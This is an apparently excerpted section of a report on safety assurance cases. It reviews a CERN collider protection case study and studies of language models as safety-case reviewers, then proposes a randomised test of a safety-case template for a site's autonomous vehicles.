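In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues measured the cost and benefit of writing one large case. It covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams. The system must remove an unstable beam within 400 microseconds. Three engineers from the firm Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote the case from public documents, using eliminative argumentation. Three senior CERN experts reviewed it.

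| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the case | 506 elements, including 105 defeaters |
| Work | 91.9 workdays |
| Relevant defeaters that the documents did not detail | 10 |
| Precision: defeaters the team thought relevant that CERN confirmed | 102 of 102 |
| Recall: relevant defeaters that the team had identified | 102 of 108, or 94 per cent |

Viger and colleagues call the 92 workdays negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection system. They would not be negligible for the site's 20 vehicles, since they amount to more than four months of one engineer's time. The figure also excludes the CERN experts' time and the work of producing the evidence, which already existed.

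The recall figure is probably too high, because its total of 108 defeaters leaves out any that both the team and the CERN experts missed. The total consists of 102 that the team found and six that emerged when the experts reviewed the team's work. A list drawn up separately by experts who had not seen the case would have been a harder test. The ten defeaters were new relative to the public documents, but CERN's engineers may already have known about them. Viger and colleagues expect lower precision and recall for less mature systems.

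The study provides little direct evidence about templates. It used no established patterns, partly because the collider is unique, and did not compare its method with another. It did find a problem that a template can prevent with a glossary. Different engineers had written "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers could not tell whether the difference was deliberate.

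The team also found six places where one branch of the argument depended on another, all of them beneath defeaters. For example, the block that absorbs the beam works safely only if the beam has its normal density, which a different part of the system monitors. Engineers who had listed only reasons for confidence in the absorber might have missed that connection. On the site, asking the same kind of question about low sun would lead engineers from the sensor to the guard.

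### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a safety case in minutes, so several researchers have tested whether one could do some of the reviewing. The November 2025 study *LLMs as Judges* gave four published assurance cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed each case separately on four criteria, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. One researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

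DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 (lower is better) when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 when it had neither. The models were better at checking form than substance. Even in its best set-up, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 for usefulness on notation but between 2.8 and 3.0 on the three criteria about the argument.

The safety case for a painkiller pump contains two claims with the same label. One, that the design prevents overinfusion, has no support, while the other has evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both identified the unsupported claim, but Gemini also reported the other as unsupported. None of the four models consistently identified claims that a case's authors had marked as unfinished.

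The models also disagreed with one another. Their average marks were fairly similar, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. A majority vote among these models would therefore have meant little.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. The researchers also had no complete list of the flaws in the four cases, so they could not calculate how many each model missed. A review could therefore score well for being clear and informative while missing the most dangerous flaw.

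*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) examines the links between claims and evidence. It compares cases by GPT-4o with human ones from two earlier studies and concludes that the model reproduced content more reliably than structure. GPT-4o recovered 99 and 75 per cent of the human elements, but its links scored only 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. The recovery figures are doubtful because the published formula pairs up elements without requiring any minimum similarity, so a case with enough elements would score well whatever their content. The link scores also need caution because the earlier data contained no links and GPT-4o had to reconstruct them.

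Ikhwantri and Marijan also tested whether software could tell which elements belong together. Three small language models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a model designed for networks of linked text scored about 0.86. A reviewer could use such a tool to find suspicious links, but Ikhwantri and Marijan make clear that it would not show whether the argument is sound.

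Language models may be more useful for suggesting doubts than for approving a case. Viger and colleagues report from related work that engineers considered a broader range of doubts when they received suggested defeaters. Mistakes also do less damage in this role, because an invented doubt wastes an engineer's time but doesn't make an unsafe vehicle look safe, as invented evidence can.

### A proposed test

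None of these studies measured what a template adds. The test proposed below would measure it for the pedestrian part of the site's safety case, but it is not an established method.

Four teams of similar experience work separately from the same folder of documents about the vehicles. The organisers draw lots to decide which two teams use the template. The other two use a plain list of subjects to consider, because a template has to be better than a simple alternative, not just better than nothing. Whoever wrote the template takes no part in the test after handing it over. The organisers publish the conditions for failure before the test starts.

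| Part | What it measures | Comparison | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams fill in the template | Whether it guides engineers to gaps in the documents | Two teams with the plain list | The template teams find no more gaps, or both miss a serious one that a comparison team finds |
| Reviewers search for planted flaws | Whether an unsound argument is easy to detect | Similar flaws in the comparison cases | Reviewers find no larger share of the flaws, or miss more than half of the serious ones |
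| Lay readers answer questions | Whether they can see the remaining risk | Readers of the comparison summaries | Fewer than eight in ten answer correctly, they do no better than the comparison readers, or they accept a flawed case as readily as a sound one |
| Teams log the cost of evidence | Whether a team can produce what the template demands | The comparison teams' costs for similar claims | An essential claim has no affordable evidence, and the template offers no narrower claim or other way to support it |

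These thresholds are only suggestions, and a test for a more dangerous system should have stricter ones.

For the first part, the organisers put ten known gaps in the folder. For example, one trial report describes an earlier sensor, the braking trials took place only on dry roads, and the guard shares the sensor's camera. The teams do not know how many gaps there are. If only one template team notices the shared camera, the difference may be due to skill. If both miss it and a comparison team does not, the template is a more likely cause. The York case studies had no comparison team, so they could not separate these two causes. The two template teams may reasonably build different arguments, but if one would let the vehicles run at dusk and the other would not, the organisers should find out why.

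For the second part, the organisers plant flaws in copies of the finished cases. They might widen "upright adults" to "pedestrians", delete low sun from the guard's conditions, or replace a trial report with one about a different vehicle. They need two sets of ten flaws, matched for difficulty, so that each reviewer can read one case of each kind without seeing the same flaw twice. For half of the reviewers, the organisers swap which set goes into which kind of case.

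With eight reviewers, there are 80 chances to find a flaw in each kind of case. Suppose the reviewers find a flaw 56 times in the template cases and 40 times in the others, or 70 per cent against 50. If every search were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on this 20-point difference would be about 15 points either way. Searches by the same reviewer are not independent, so the real margin is probably wider, and a test of this size can detect only a large improvement. The organisers should also record false alarms and the time each review takes. Language models can review the same cases, and the planted flaws would provide the answer key that *LLMs as Judges* lacked.

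Organisers can plant only the flaws they think of, and those may be easier to find than the flaws that hurt people. An independent adviser should therefore assess any doubts the reviewers raise about anything besides the planted flaws.

The third part adapts Graydon's proposed comprehension experiment. Forty people without technical training, such as site managers and landowners, each read a one-page summary and answer questions:

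- About how many people will the sensor miss in a week?
- Is it more likely to miss a visitor or a member of staff in any one encounter?
- In what conditions should the vehicles stay in the garage?
- Would you accept this risk, and on what conditions?

Half of the readers in each group receive a version whose summary states that the trials included no visitors. If these readers are as willing to accept the risk as the others, the summary reassures people without helping them decide. Only ten readers would see each version, so a small difference would mean little.

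For the fourth part, each team estimates the money, working hours and days of trials that the evidence for each claim will require. Nobody will run 300 days of encounters to test a template, so the organisers randomly choose one claim that is practical to test, and each team produces the evidence for it. An independent tester estimates what the plans for the other claims would require. If the evidence for the chosen claim takes three times the estimated resources, the other estimates are suspect too. The template may have led its teams to include necessary trials that the comparison teams overlooked, so needing more resources does not by itself count against it.

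A defence ministry or a large manufacturer could afford the test. The CERN team produced about 5.5 elements per workday. At that rate, one team would need about 18 workdays to produce a 100-element case, and four teams would need about 73 in total. Eight reviewers at two days each would add 16, and forty readers at an hour each would add about five. The total of 94 workdays is close to what the CERN case took, but excludes the organisers' preparation and the cost of the evidence. An author with less money could run only the second and third parts on existing cases, but would learn nothing about how well the template guides engineers.

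Four teams cannot represent all engineers, so other organisers would have to repeat the test with different people and vehicles. The test also cannot show that the template prevents injuries, because showing that would require years of records from many sites.

If a template fails one part of the test, its developers can revise it, for instance by adding a question about causes that affect both the sensor and the guard. They then need to retest it with new teams, gaps and flaws, because a template revised to reveal ten known gaps will probably reveal those ten but may be no better at revealing others.
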